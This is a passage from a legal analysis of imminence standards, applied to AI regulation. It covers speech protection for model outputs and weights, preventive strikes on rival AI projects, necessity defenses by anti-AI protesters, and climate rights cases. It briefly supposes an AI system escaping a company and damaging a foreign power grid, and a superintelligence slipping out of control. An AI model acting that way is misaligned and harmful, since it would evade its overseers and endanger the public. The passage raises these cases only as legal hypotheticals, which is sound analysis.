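The residents also have representation in court if a law exists, because the attorney general defends it and the judge must weigh the public interest. In Minnesota, Judge Frank weighed that interest and found that the balance tipped "steeply" toward the state. But an attorney general may agree to stop enforcing a law, as Colorado's did, and has no law to defend if the legislature hasn't passed one.

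On balance, the unequal treatment is reasonable if it rests on differences in evidence, but hard to defend if it rests on whose losses matter. A resident with evidence as good as the fuel producers' should get the same hearing. Courts should also be wary of combining easy standing for developers with long preliminary injunctions. If a court suspended a law on dangerous training runs for two years and then upheld it, the developer might have built the system in the meantime.

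### What the government must prove when it restricts speech

A developer that brings a free speech claim has two advantages. Courts treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm, and the state may have to prove that the law is justified instead of relying on the "rational speculation" that is enough for ordinary safety rules.

*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) contains the best-known imminence requirement in speech law. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had told a filmed rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government continued to suppress white people. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only if it is directed to producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana*, the Court applied the rule to an antiwar protester who had shouted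 that the crowd would take the street "later", and held that the action he described was not imminent.

The imminence requirement makes sense for persuasion, because listeners can reconsider and other people can answer the speaker before anyone acts. Instructions are different, since a counterargument doesn't make a recipe for nerve gas less useful. A federal appeals court recognized this difference in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), when it let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer had followed it. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it meant to help criminals, and an AI developer would not make that concession.

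Courts are most suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance, called prior restraints. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case, the government tried to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War and lost six to three. In a short joint opinion, the Court said only that the government had not met its heavy burden. The often-quoted test, that publication can be blocked only if it will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", comes from a concurrence by Justice Potter Stewart that one other justice joined.

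In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a district court found that the government had met that burden. A magazine planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government asked Judge Robert Warren to stop it. Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since only a country with large industrial resources could build the weapon. But he thought it might help such a country build one sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would restrict the magazine's rights for a time, while wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war. He granted a preliminary injunction.

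Nobody could have built a bomb from the article within weeks, so the harm was not immediate in the ordinary sense. But publication would have caused an immediate loss of control, since nobody can take back a secret once it is in print. Warren in effect applied the "last window of opportunity" standard to speech. The order lasted about six months, until another newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case. As Mark and Scher point out, no higher court reviewed the ruling, and it does not bind other judges.

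The Supreme Court has since demanded evidence more explicitly. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children. A law that restricts speech because of its content must pass strict scrutiny, so California had to identify an "actual problem" and show that the restriction was necessary to solve it. The state's studies found small correlations between violent games and aggression but did not show that the games caused it. When California asked the Court to defer to the legislature's prediction, Justice Antonin Scalia refused, writing that because the state "bears the risk of uncertainty, ambiguous proof will not suffice."

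*Brown* requires evidence of causation, but it does not require the harm to be near. Forecasts about unbuilt systems usually lack such evidence. To defend a rule about weapon instructions, a state would do better with an experiment comparing how far novices get with and without a model's help than with a letter from worried experts.

### Are code and models speech?

These tests apply only if the law restricts speech, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether software or AI output counts as speech. Several lower courts have treated source code as speech because programmers read it. In a case brought by Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program, a Ninth Circuit panel agreed in 1999 but stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption export rules before the rehearing.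 In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order concerned what the program did.

Mark and Scher would treat the parts of an AI system separately under the First Amendment. It probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, teach and discuss them. Model weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, instruct a machine, and nobody discusses them one by one. Mark and Scher compare an AI system to a skyscraper, whose appearance may be expressive although its elevator shafts are not.

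If that argument rests on legibility, it would also exclude digital photographs, which the law protects even though nobody can read their bytes. xAI went further in its Colorado suit and argued that an AI model is itself protected expression, according to LexisNexis (2026). Developers do make choices about a model's tone and values that resemble an editor's. But unlike a photographer, who chooses the picture, a developer usually does not know what a model will write, and a model's ability to break into a computer does not express anything.

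The case for protecting outputs is stronger because people read them, and the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to produce, as an extension of that person's own speech. They doubt that a model has speech rights of its own, since hearing something does not make its source a speaker. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, in a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

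### Outputs, papers, weights and training

If model outputs are speech, a law punishing developers for outputs that advocate violent revolution would have to satisfy *Brandenburg*. It would probably fail, because developers rarely intend any user to commit a crime. A law about what chatbots may discuss with adults or children would more likely have to satisfy *Brown*. A state suing over a model's help with a particular crime could rely on the reasoning in *Rice* if it could show that the developer knew enough about what the model was doing.

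Research papers have the strongest protection. Mark and Scher consider a scheme for keeping dangerous AI research secret and conclude that enforcing it would be a classic prior restraint, subject to the Pentagon Papers standard. They find no clear precedent for restraining publication over a speculative risk, even an existential one. The government could cite *Progressive*, but Judge Warren's ruling in that case concerned hydrogen bombs, which were already known to work.

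Published weights fall in between. If weights are speech, a licensing system for releasing them would also restrain speech in advance, but courts accept licensing that has clear standards, quick decisions and judicial review, and that makes the government justify a refusal. Mark and Scher add that a test for bioweapon instructions might count as regulating content, which would bring in strict scrutiny. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training foreign terrorist groups, even in peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack. The comparison is imperfect because that ban covered help given in coordination with a terrorist group, and a company that posts its weights online isn't coordinating with anyone.

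A closer precedent is *Defense Distributed v. State Department* (2016), about computer files for 3D-printing guns. The Fifth Circuit refused to let the company post the files while its speech claim was pending. The majority reasoned that any harm to the company would be temporary, but files posted in the meantime would stay online essentially forever. The same reasoning would apply to AI model weights, and the government would not have to prove imminent harm while the claim was pending.

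Courts apply a less strict test to laws that require disclosure. Judge Bernal thought that California's training data law probably concerned commercial speech, because it informs people who are choosing a product. The state therefore had to show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning under that test, but not a likelihood. Developers could argue that a stricter test should apply to reports about catastrophic risk, because those reports resemble product labels less than data summaries do.

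A rule about training is the easiest to defend, because running computers is conduct. Since *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a man who burned his draft card, the government has been able to regulate conduct for reasons unrelated to expression, even if the regulation also limits some speech. Developers could reasonably respond that *Brown* treats creating speech like distributing it, and that a language model needs computing power as a newspaper needs paper and ink, on which the Court struck down a special tax in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). A state would reply that it limits training because of what the finished system could do, such as attack a power grid, and would want the statute not to mention the model's opinions.

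Even if a court applied the First Amendment to such a rule, it would probably accept a reasonable prediction of harm. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that forced the app's Chinese owner to sell it or leave the American market. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and used intermediate scrutiny. It held that Congress could act on a reasonable inference, drawn from substantial evidence, that China might use the app to collect Americans' data, even though the owner objected that China might never do so.

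## When may a state or a person act first, without a court?

Without the Security Council's permission, a state may use force against another state only in self-defense, and most international lawyers think an attack must at least be about to begin. A person who breaks the law to prevent a greater harm usually has to show that the harm was about to happen. In both situations people act on their own forecasts, and a court or the Council may judge them afterwards.

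### How early a state may use force

The UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another, but Article 51 allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. A state that acts in self-defense must immediately report its actions to the Council and, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out, bears the burden of justifying them.

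Read literally, Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence only once an attack is under way. Kevin Jon Heller attributes this view to the 120 countries of the Non-Aligned Movement, which declared in 2019 that the article is restrictive and should not be reinterpreted (*The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law*, Opinio Juris, 2025).

Many lawyers would also allow force against an imminent attack, relying on British and American letters about the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River into New York and burned it. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 1842 the British envoy, Lord Ashburton, accepted the principle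 but argued that the raid had satisfied it. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, interprets the formula strictly, requiring that the attack be unavoidable and so close that the state has no time to try anything else.

The loosest standard is the last window of opportunity, which drops the requirement that the attack be close in time. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of military law, has defended it for more than 20 years. In a 2022 version that Heller quotes, the enemy must be able to attack and have decided to do so, and the defender must have no later chance to protect itself effectively.

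In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published principles that support a similar approach to armed groups such as al-Qaeda. Under these principles, a government should consider how immediate and probable an attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, how much damage it would do, and whether there is likely to be a later, less harmful chance to stop it. The government need not know exactly where or how the attack will come if it has a reasonable and objective basis for expecting one. Lubell would not call such a vague threat imminent. Britain, the United States and Australia have endorsed versions of Bethlehem's approach. But he wrote it for groups that were already fighting, so applying it to another country's research program would extend it a long way.

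Preventive war fails all of these tests. A state wages it to keep a rival from becoming able to attack, whether or not the rival has decided to. Schmitt considers it unlawful, and Roscini finds "no basis whatsoever" for it in Article 51 or in the general practice of states.

### From Osirak to Iran

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building near Baghdad. Israel said Iraq would use it to make bombs. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) quotes the American view that a "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" does not by itself justify force. The US ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, raised a narrower objection in the Council, that Israel had not exhausted peaceful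 means. On her reasoning, a state that had tried diplomacy and failed might have a better case for striking first.

When Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, the Council did nothing. On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military leaders and scientists, and on June 22 the United States bombed three of the sites. Galbraith (2025), in *United States Bombs Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, reports that, according to American intelligence at the start of that year, Iran could have produced weapons-grade uranium within days but was at least a year from putting a warhead on a missile and had not made a final decision to build one.

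Israel told the Council that this had been "the last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". Schmitt's 2022 test is about stopping an attack, not the acquisition of a weapon. Schmitt still thought the strikes might be lawful, because a state could treat an enemy likely to acquire a nuclear weapon in the near term as if it already had one. Heller objects that nobody can say whether "near term" means a week, a month or a year.

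He counts at most four states that have claimed a right to act in the last window of opportunity: Britain, the United States, Australia and, since 2025, Israel. At the Council's emergency meeting, only Israel clearly supported the American bombing, while Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone doubted or denied that it was lawful. Because the United States can veto the Council's resolutions, the Council could not have condemned it as it had condemned Israel in 1981.

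The two countries attacked Iran again, on a larger scale, on February 28, 2026. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *The Legality of the Joint Kinetic Operation* (2026) defended the attack, arguing that a threat becomes imminent when the technical window for preventing a catastrophe is about to close. But according to Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026), Schmitt and two colleagues had written before the attack that the justification he had been willing to consider in 2025 no longer applied.

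In April the State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published a memorandum saying that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence" because it and Israel were already in an armed conflict with Iran (reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law*, 2026). He added in a footnote that, in practice, the last effective chance to stop a nuclear attack would come before Iran had a weapon. Just Security replied that President Trump had declared the 2025 war officially over, and that an ongoing conflict doesn't remove the need to show that force was necessary.

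Governments objected to the attack less than lawyers did. Canada and Australia supported it within hours. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that Britain, France and Germany at first said only that they had not taken part. Spain and Italy called the attack unlawful, and China and Russia condemned it. Belgium's foreign minister said that it did not comply with the norms but was "justified for global security".

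A new customary rule can form only if states believe they are acting lawfully, so the Belgian statement is evidence for the old rule. A government that struck a rival's AI project would probably face milder criticism than Israel did in 1981, but its legal case would be hardly any stronger.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists expect governments to consider such a strike. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

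Their argument starts with a country watching a rival approach superintelligence. The rival might gain the power to dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of the system and harm everyone. Either way, the watching country has a reason to stop the project, and in their view it has the means, because large AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage. A government that expects its rivals to disable its project has little reason to bid for dominance, so the threat of sabotage may keep the peace without anyone carrying it out.

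The authors deny advocating attacks. They say they are describing incentives states already have, as Cold War analysts described mutual assured destruction, and suggesting ways to keep the standoff stable.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction differs legally from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, when Article 51 plainly applies, but under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction a state threatens to act before anyone has attacked it. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that threatening force is unlawful if using it would be. If bombing a data center would violate the Charter, so would threatening to bomb it, even if the threat worked and nobody was hurt.

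It would also be hard to know when to act. A missile launch is visible, but nobody agrees on what an AI project looks like just before it produces a superintelligence. Suppose an intelligence service watches 21 projects, one of which would lead to an attack. It recognizes the dangerous project 90 percent of the time and wrongly accuses each harmless one 5 percent of the time. It can expect 0.9 correct alarms and one false alarm (20 × 0.05), so slightly more than half of its alarms would be false. These figures are invented, but the same problem arises whenever dangerous projects are rare.

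Defenses may encourage earlier attacks. Heller asks whether, under the last-window test, a state may strike earlier if its target is about to become harder to hit. If so, a country that starts to protect its data centers gives its rivals a reason to attack before it finishes. This is a problem for AGI (artificial general intelligence) Rideout, a strategy from the American research institute RAND that would deter conflict by making the country's AI industry more resilient. Still, resilience threatens nobody directly, and a country that can survive a rival's success has less reason to prevent it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a critique of Hendrycks and his coauthors, also favors resilience, mutual restraint and assurances over threats of preventive war.

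### How likely is a preventive attack?

Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the factors that push states toward preventive war and apply them to AGI. A version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms. An attack appears more likely from a state that already has AGI and wants to remain the only one than from a state trying to stop a rival from getting it first.

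The more likely attack would also be harder to defend in law. A state with the world's only AGI would have trouble claiming that it was about to lose its last chance to protect itself from a weaker rival. Its real interest would be in keeping its advantage, which the Charter doesn't protect.

These judgments concern a situation that has never occurred, and they depend partly on what leaders believe. Clark (2025) warns in *Import AI 430* that officials who learn from the research how powerful AI may become could be more willing to fight over it.

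American analysts have begun to discuss the option openly. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents and hazards, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), describes the report as suggesting military strikes and says that critics widely called the idea reckless. Holding an exercise breaks no law, and it might show officials how weak the legal case for intervening would be.

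### Can building an AI system be an armed attack?

Building a system is not an armed attack under any standard that states have proposed. The International Court of Justice ruled in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that an armed attack is a grave use of force, judged by its scale and effects. It also said that international law limits a state's weapons only where the state has agreed to a limit. The United States takes the broader view that any unlawful use of force can trigger self-defense, but a company training a model isn't using force against anyone.

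Building an AI system could become part of a threat if a government announced that it would use the finished system to disarm its neighbors. Under Schmitt's 2022 test, the neighbors would still have to wait until the system was able to disarm them. His looser 2025 version would let them act when the government was likely to get the system soon. But most AI developers say they want to cure diseases and make money, and their governments haven't announced any attack. Without evidence of a decision to attack, a strike on their data centers would be preventive.

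An accident fits the law of self-defense even less well. Lawyers disagree about whether an armed attack must be intentional, but no government treated the radiation that spread from Chernobyl across Europe in 1986 as an armed attack by the Soviet Union. If an AI system escaped from a private company and damaged another country's power grid, that country would also have to show that the company's government was responsible, or that the right of self-defense covers attacks by private actors. States still disagree about the second point.

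A state that bombed a laboratory to prevent human extinction would in effect claim to act for everyone. Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) holds that force in the global interest requires a Security Council mandate. The Council can act against any "threat to the peace" without finding that an attack is imminent. In 2004 it used this power to order all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. But the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are, can each veto a resolution.

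Governments could agree on a different rule among themselves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would ban the largest training runs and recognize that self-defense might require preemptive action against a project to build a superintelligence. Countries that joined could consent to inspections and even to having their own facilities shut down. But a treaty cannot take away the rights of countries that stay out, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. Force against a country outside the treaty would therefore still need the Security Council's approval or a genuine case of self-defense.

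Even in a lawful war, not every data center would be a lawful target. Roscini notes that the laws of war forbid attacks on civilian objects, even if an attack would help repel the enemy. A data center that trains models for the army may be a military objective, but many such centers also serve hospitals and banks, and an attacker would have to weigh the harm to civilians.

### Sabotage short of force

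A government that secretly damages a rival's project needs to show an armed attack only if the operation amounts to force, which depends mainly on its effects. Many governments say that a cyber operation is a use of force if it causes physical damage comparable to a bomb's. They agree much less about operations that only delete data or interrupt work.

Below that level, sabotage can still break other rules. A state may not coerce another on matters the other is free to decide, which normally include whether to develop AI. France and Germany also treat some cyber operations as violations of sovereignty, while Britain has denied that sovereignty creates a separate rule against such operations.

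A state can excuse some unlawful acts as countermeasures, which are proportionate steps to make another state obey the law. Countermeasures may not involve force, and they must respond to a wrong the other state has already committed. No general rule of international law forbids training a powerful model, so a state that sabotaged a rival's training run would have no prior wrong to respond to. It would have a better argument if the rival had broken a treaty or knowingly let its territory be used to harm other countries.

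Many ways of slowing a rival need no legal justification. Unless it has promised otherwise, a government can refuse to sell advanced chips, deny visas to researchers or end scientific cooperation, however distant the danger.

### A grave and imminent peril

A state that breaks an obligation in order to avert a disaster may plead necessity, even if nobody has wronged it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions in 2001. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a "grave and imminent peril", and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states owed the obligation or of the international community. A state that helped to cause the situation cannot use the plea.

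The Commission's best example is the 1967 *Torrey Canyon* oil spill. The tanker, registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall outside British waters. After other measures failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. But the oil was already leaking, and the target was an abandoned ship.

Hungary relied on a less certain danger in the Danube case, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. It had agreed with Czechoslovakia in 1977 to build a system of dams, but suspended work in 1989 because it feared for Budapest's drinking water and for wildlife. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that protecting the environment could be an essential interest, but ruled against Hungary. The Court held that a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain, but found that the dangers Hungary described were uncertain and that it could have dealt with them in other ways,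 such as treating the water, even if these cost more. The Court added that Hungary could not have relied on necessity anyway, because it had helped to bring the situation about.

A state that pleaded necessity over a rival's AI project would have trouble on each of these points. Scher and colleagues call a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and as a matter of policy they are surely right, but a 10 percent chance is not a certainty. The German judges in the collider case said that a graver harm could be less probable, but the Court did not. The plea would also be awkward for the United States or China, because each has AI developers and has arguably contributed to the danger. A country without an AI industry could make the argument more credibly, but it would usually have less power to act.

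Under the Commission's rules, necessity cannot justify a breach of the most basic norms, including the ban on aggression, so it could not excuse a bombing campaign. It would be more useful to a country that stopped exporting chips in breach of a trade agreement, or that carried out a cyber operation short of force.

### Rules for the time before a conflict

The law on force between states has little to regulate while a dangerous system is being built. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that this gap is a mistake. International law covers the decision to go to war and the conduct of war, but largely neglects preparation for war. The choices designers make when building military AI, including how they interpret the law, affect how it operates in battle and may lead to violations years later.

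Lubin therefore wants international law to adopt *jus ante bellum*, or just preparation for war, an idea from moral philosophy. He identifies four kinds of preparation to examine: developing and trading weapons, placing forces or capabilities in advance, gathering intelligence, and training soldiers. Some technologies, such as military AI, may need their own treaties. In other areas, lawyers could interpret existing treaties with preparation in mind, within the limits of their text and purpose.

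A limited duty of this type already exists. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that studies or develops a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use. This duty applies without proof that the state is about to use the weapon. But each state reviews its own weapons. The United States has not joined the protocol, although it reviews new weapons under its own rules.

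Lubin's approach would make a government answer for its choices earlier without allowing a rival to use force earlier, which is an advantage over a looser definition of imminence. But it suits weapons better than general-purpose systems, because a company building a superintelligence to sell office software would deny that it was preparing for war.

### Protesters who plead necessity

A person charged with a crime can also plead necessity. The standard example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit required defendants to show that they chose the lesser evil, acted to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expected their act to help prevent it directly, and had no legal alternative. The defendants had disrupted a tax office in Tucson to protest American policy in El Salvador. The court held that people who break one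 law to protest a different law or policy can never plead necessity, partly because they can always petition Congress.

Climate protesters have had the most success with the necessity defense in Washington State, where imminence is not a separate element. Ken Ward closed a valve on an oil pipeline in 2016, and a state appeals court overturned his conviction in 2019 because the trial judge had not let him argue necessity to the jury. In 2021 the state's supreme court ruled in the case of George Taylor, a pastor who had stood on railroad tracks to protest coal and oil trains. It held that a protester can use a history of futile attempts to argue that legal alternatives were not reasonable. These rulings let defendants argue necessity but did not decide that their actions were necessary.

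A group played tennis inside a Credit Suisse branch in Switzerland to protest the bank's fossil fuel investments. A trial judge acquitted them on grounds of necessity in 2020, but an appeals court reversed the acquittal, and in 2021 the country's highest court agreed that they had not faced an imminent danger.

San Francisco prosecuted members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and they planned to apply the argument to AI. In November 2025 an investigator from the public defender's office walked onto a theater stage and subpoenaed Sam Altman as a potential witness. The group said its trial would be the first in which ordinary jurors considered whether AI might cause human extinction. It is unclear how the case ended.

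In California, a defendant who claims necessity must prove that they acted in an emergency to prevent significant harm and had no adequate legal alternative. Altman's past warnings about extinction could help show that the protesters' fear was sincere and reasonable, but not that there was an emergency on the day of the protest. A prosecutor could also point to lawsuits like Hunt's as a legal alternative. The protesters might answer, as Taylor did, that an alternative that always fails is not a reasonable one, but California courts do not have to follow Washington's.

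The protesters would have even more trouble showing that their act could prevent the harm. Ward closed a valve and stopped the flow of oil through a pipeline, at least for a while. Blocking an office door delays some employees for a few hours, but the computers that train OpenAI's models keep running in other cities.

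## Have human rights and climate courts relaxed the requirement?

Since 2019, courts have ordered European governments to act against climate harm that may be decades away. The judges relaxed the requirement that harm be imminent and relied instead on scientific agreement and official targets, which are largely missing for AI.

These cases rest on human rights treaties and national constitutions, which require governments to avoid harming people and to protect them from some dangers. A claimant therefore sues the state for failing to control a danger, even if a private company is creating it.

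### A nuclear plant and a rising sea

The leading strict ruling is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997). The ten applicants lived within about five kilometers of the Mühleberg nuclear plant, whose operator wanted to run it indefinitely and raise its output by 10 percent. They argued that the plant had serious, irreparable construction defects. The Swiss government rejected their objection, along with some 28,000 others, and extended the license to 2002. Swiss law allowed no appeal to a court, and the applicants complained that this violated their right to a hearing.

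The applicants lost by twelve votes to eight. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Swiss law entitled them to protection from nuclear risks and that the dispute was genuine. But it held that they had not shown that they personally faced a danger that was "not only serious but also specific and, above all, imminent".

This reasoning is circular. The neighbors wanted a court to hear evidence about whether the plant was dangerous, and they lost because they had not already proved that it was. Judge Louis-Edmond Pettiti, writing for seven of the dissenters, asked whether people would "first have to be irradiated" before they could sue. The government itself treated the neighbors as at special risk in its emergency plan. Pettiti quoted their point that the authorities had given them iodine tablets in advance, while people farther away would get tablets only after an incident.

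According to UNEP, the United Nations' environment agency, the court later applied the same test in *Athanassoglou* to people living near another Swiss nuclear plant. Both cases were about access to a court, so neither decided how imminent a danger must be before a state has to protect people's lives.

The UN Human Rights Committee, a group of experts that monitors a worldwide treaty on civil and political rights, came closer to that question in the case of Ioane Teitiota. Teitiota was from Kiribati, a Pacific country whose islands rise no more than three meters above the sea. He told New Zealand's asylum tribunal about salty wells, dying crops, knee-deep floods and deadly disputes over scarce land. New Zealand deported him in 2015.

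A person who complains to the UN Human Rights Committee must ordinarily show that a violation has happened or is imminent. In its *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2020), the committee held that in a deportation case this requirement applies mainly to the decision to deport. How soon the harm would follow affects only how real the risk is. The committee therefore heard Teitiota's complaint about his deportation, although the worst harm he feared was years away.

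The same approach could help someone challenging a government's decision to approve a dangerous AI system, since the approval might be imminent even if the harm is not. But most governments do not approve AI systems before developers train them, so there is usually no decision to challenge.

Teitiota lost on the merits, although the committee accepted that the rising sea would probably make Kiribati uninhabitable. He had estimated that this would take 10 to 15 years, and the committee thought Kiribati and other countries could use that time to protect or move people. It also asked only whether New Zealand's authorities had made a clear error. In dissent, Duncan Laki Muhumuza compared the deportation to forcing a drowning person back onto a sinking ship because other passengers were on board.

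The majority's reasoning resembles the idea of the last window of opportunity, because it treated the claim as premature as long as someone could still prevent the harm. But the committee had a reason to expect that someone would try, since it noted that Kiribati was carrying out a plan for adapting to climate change. If a government had no plan for controlling advanced AI, the passage of 10 or 15 years alone would be a poor reason to expect people to be safe.

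### "Immediate" without "soon"

Urgenda, a Dutch foundation, won the first major ruling on harm further in the future. In December 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld an order requiring the country to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 percent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020.

The order rested on the European Convention on Human Rights, under which a state must protect life from any "real and immediate risk" it knows about. The Dutch government argued that climate change was too global and unspecific to qualify. The judges replied that an "immediate" risk is one that directly threatens the people involved, whether or not it will happen soon. A danger to much of the population could therefore count even if it was a few decades away.

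The judges could take this step safely because the two sides agreed about the science. The government accepted that warming threatened life and that emissions had to fall quickly. In 2007, the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, had published a scenario in which developed countries cut their emissions by 25 to 40 percent by 2020, and governments had repeatedly endorsed that range. The Netherlands had aimed for 30 percent until 2011. It then settled for 20 percent as part of a European target, without explaining why that would be enough.

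The Supreme Court of the Netherlands could therefore use a figure that governments had already accepted. It chose the bottom of the range and let politicians decide how to reach it, which weakened the objection that judges were making policy.

The government also argued that Dutch cuts would hardly affect the world's temperature, but the judges held that each country must do its part, however small. American judges face a similar problem when they ask whether an order would help the plaintiff, as in *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

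### A law that uses up later freedom

In *Neubauer*, young people and others, including residents of Bangladesh and Nepal, challenged a German climate law that required a 55 percent cut in emissions by 2030 but set few rules for the years after that. They argued mainly that the state was failing to protect their lives and health. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected this argument because legislators have leeway in choosing how to protect people, according to its press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021).

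They won with an argument about freedom. Germany's constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, and the judges read this as a duty to stop global warming eventually. The legislature had defined that goal by the limits in the Paris Agreement, so Germany could emit only a limited amount of additional carbon dioxide. The government's environmental advisers estimated this budget at 6.7 billion tons from 2020. The law would have let Germany use most of it by 2030, leaving less than 1 billion tons, which would have lasted less than a year and a half at the 2019 rate of about 0.7 billion tons a year.

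Almost everything people do still causes emissions, so the state would have had to impose drastic restrictions after 2030. The judges considered the law already a threat to people's later freedom, and an irreversible one, because an emissions budget can't be used twice. They gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to plan the later cuts in more detail.

The ruling avoided the problem of imminence by treating future legal restrictions as the threatened harm. The constitution itself would eventually require those restrictions, so the judges did not have to predict when a flood or a heat wave would hurt a particular complainant. Minnerop writes in *The ‘Advance Interference-Like Effect’ of Climate Targets* that the ruling revolutionized the traditional idea of what counts as an interference with a right.

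Someone could similarly argue that if governments let dangerous AI models and the chips that run them spread everywhere, the only way to control them later might be to monitor everyone's computers. But no constitution requires a state to halt AI at a particular level of ability, and nobody has calculated how much more development it would take to reach such a level, so these harsh restrictions are only one possible future.

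The Federal Constitutional Court also said that legislators must take account of mere indications of serious or irreversible environmental harm, if they are sufficiently reliable. The court had earlier rejected the complaint of the woman who feared the Large Hadron Collider, because she could not give a coherent account of the danger. In both cases it was willing to consider uncertain harm but required good evidence for it.

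### Four women and an association

In April 2024, the European Court of Human Rights decided a climate case brought by four older Swiss women and an association that, according to Greenpeace, represented more than 2,500 women aged 64 and over. They complained that Switzerland was doing too little about warming and argued that heat waves were especially dangerous for women of their age.

The four women did not qualify as victims. According to ESCR-Net's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, an individual must show a "high intensity of exposure" to the harm, and there must be a pressing need to protect that person individually. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) describes the threshold as especially high because the court does not allow people to complain merely on behalf of the public.

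But the association could sue without showing that any of its members would have qualified alone. US federal courts require that showing. In *Neubauer*, by contrast, the individuals had standing but the environmental associations did not.

According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Grand Chamber rulings in the climate change cases*, people have a right to effective state protection from serious harm to their lives, health and well-being caused by climate change. The judges found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the convention. It had missed earlier targets and had not set a carbon budget or equivalent limit on its emissions. As in Germany, the judges could identify a failure before most of the harm had happened because they had a measurable quantity to assess.

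They also found that Swiss courts had wrongly refused to hear the association. In that part of the ruling, they loosened the test from the nuclear plant cases. They said that if a future harm is real and highly probable unless someone acts, a claim should not fail only because the harm is not strictly imminent. This relaxes the requirement about time but still demands a high probability of harm, so a claimant who fears a 5 percent chance of an AI catastrophe would not meet it.

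The dissenting judge, Tim Eicke, thought the majority had gone beyond what the court could legitimately do. The ruling's reach is also uncertain, because the judges wrote their tests for victims and associations specifically for climate change. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* found that questions about the judgment's exact impact remained unanswered more than a year later.

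### The world court's opinion

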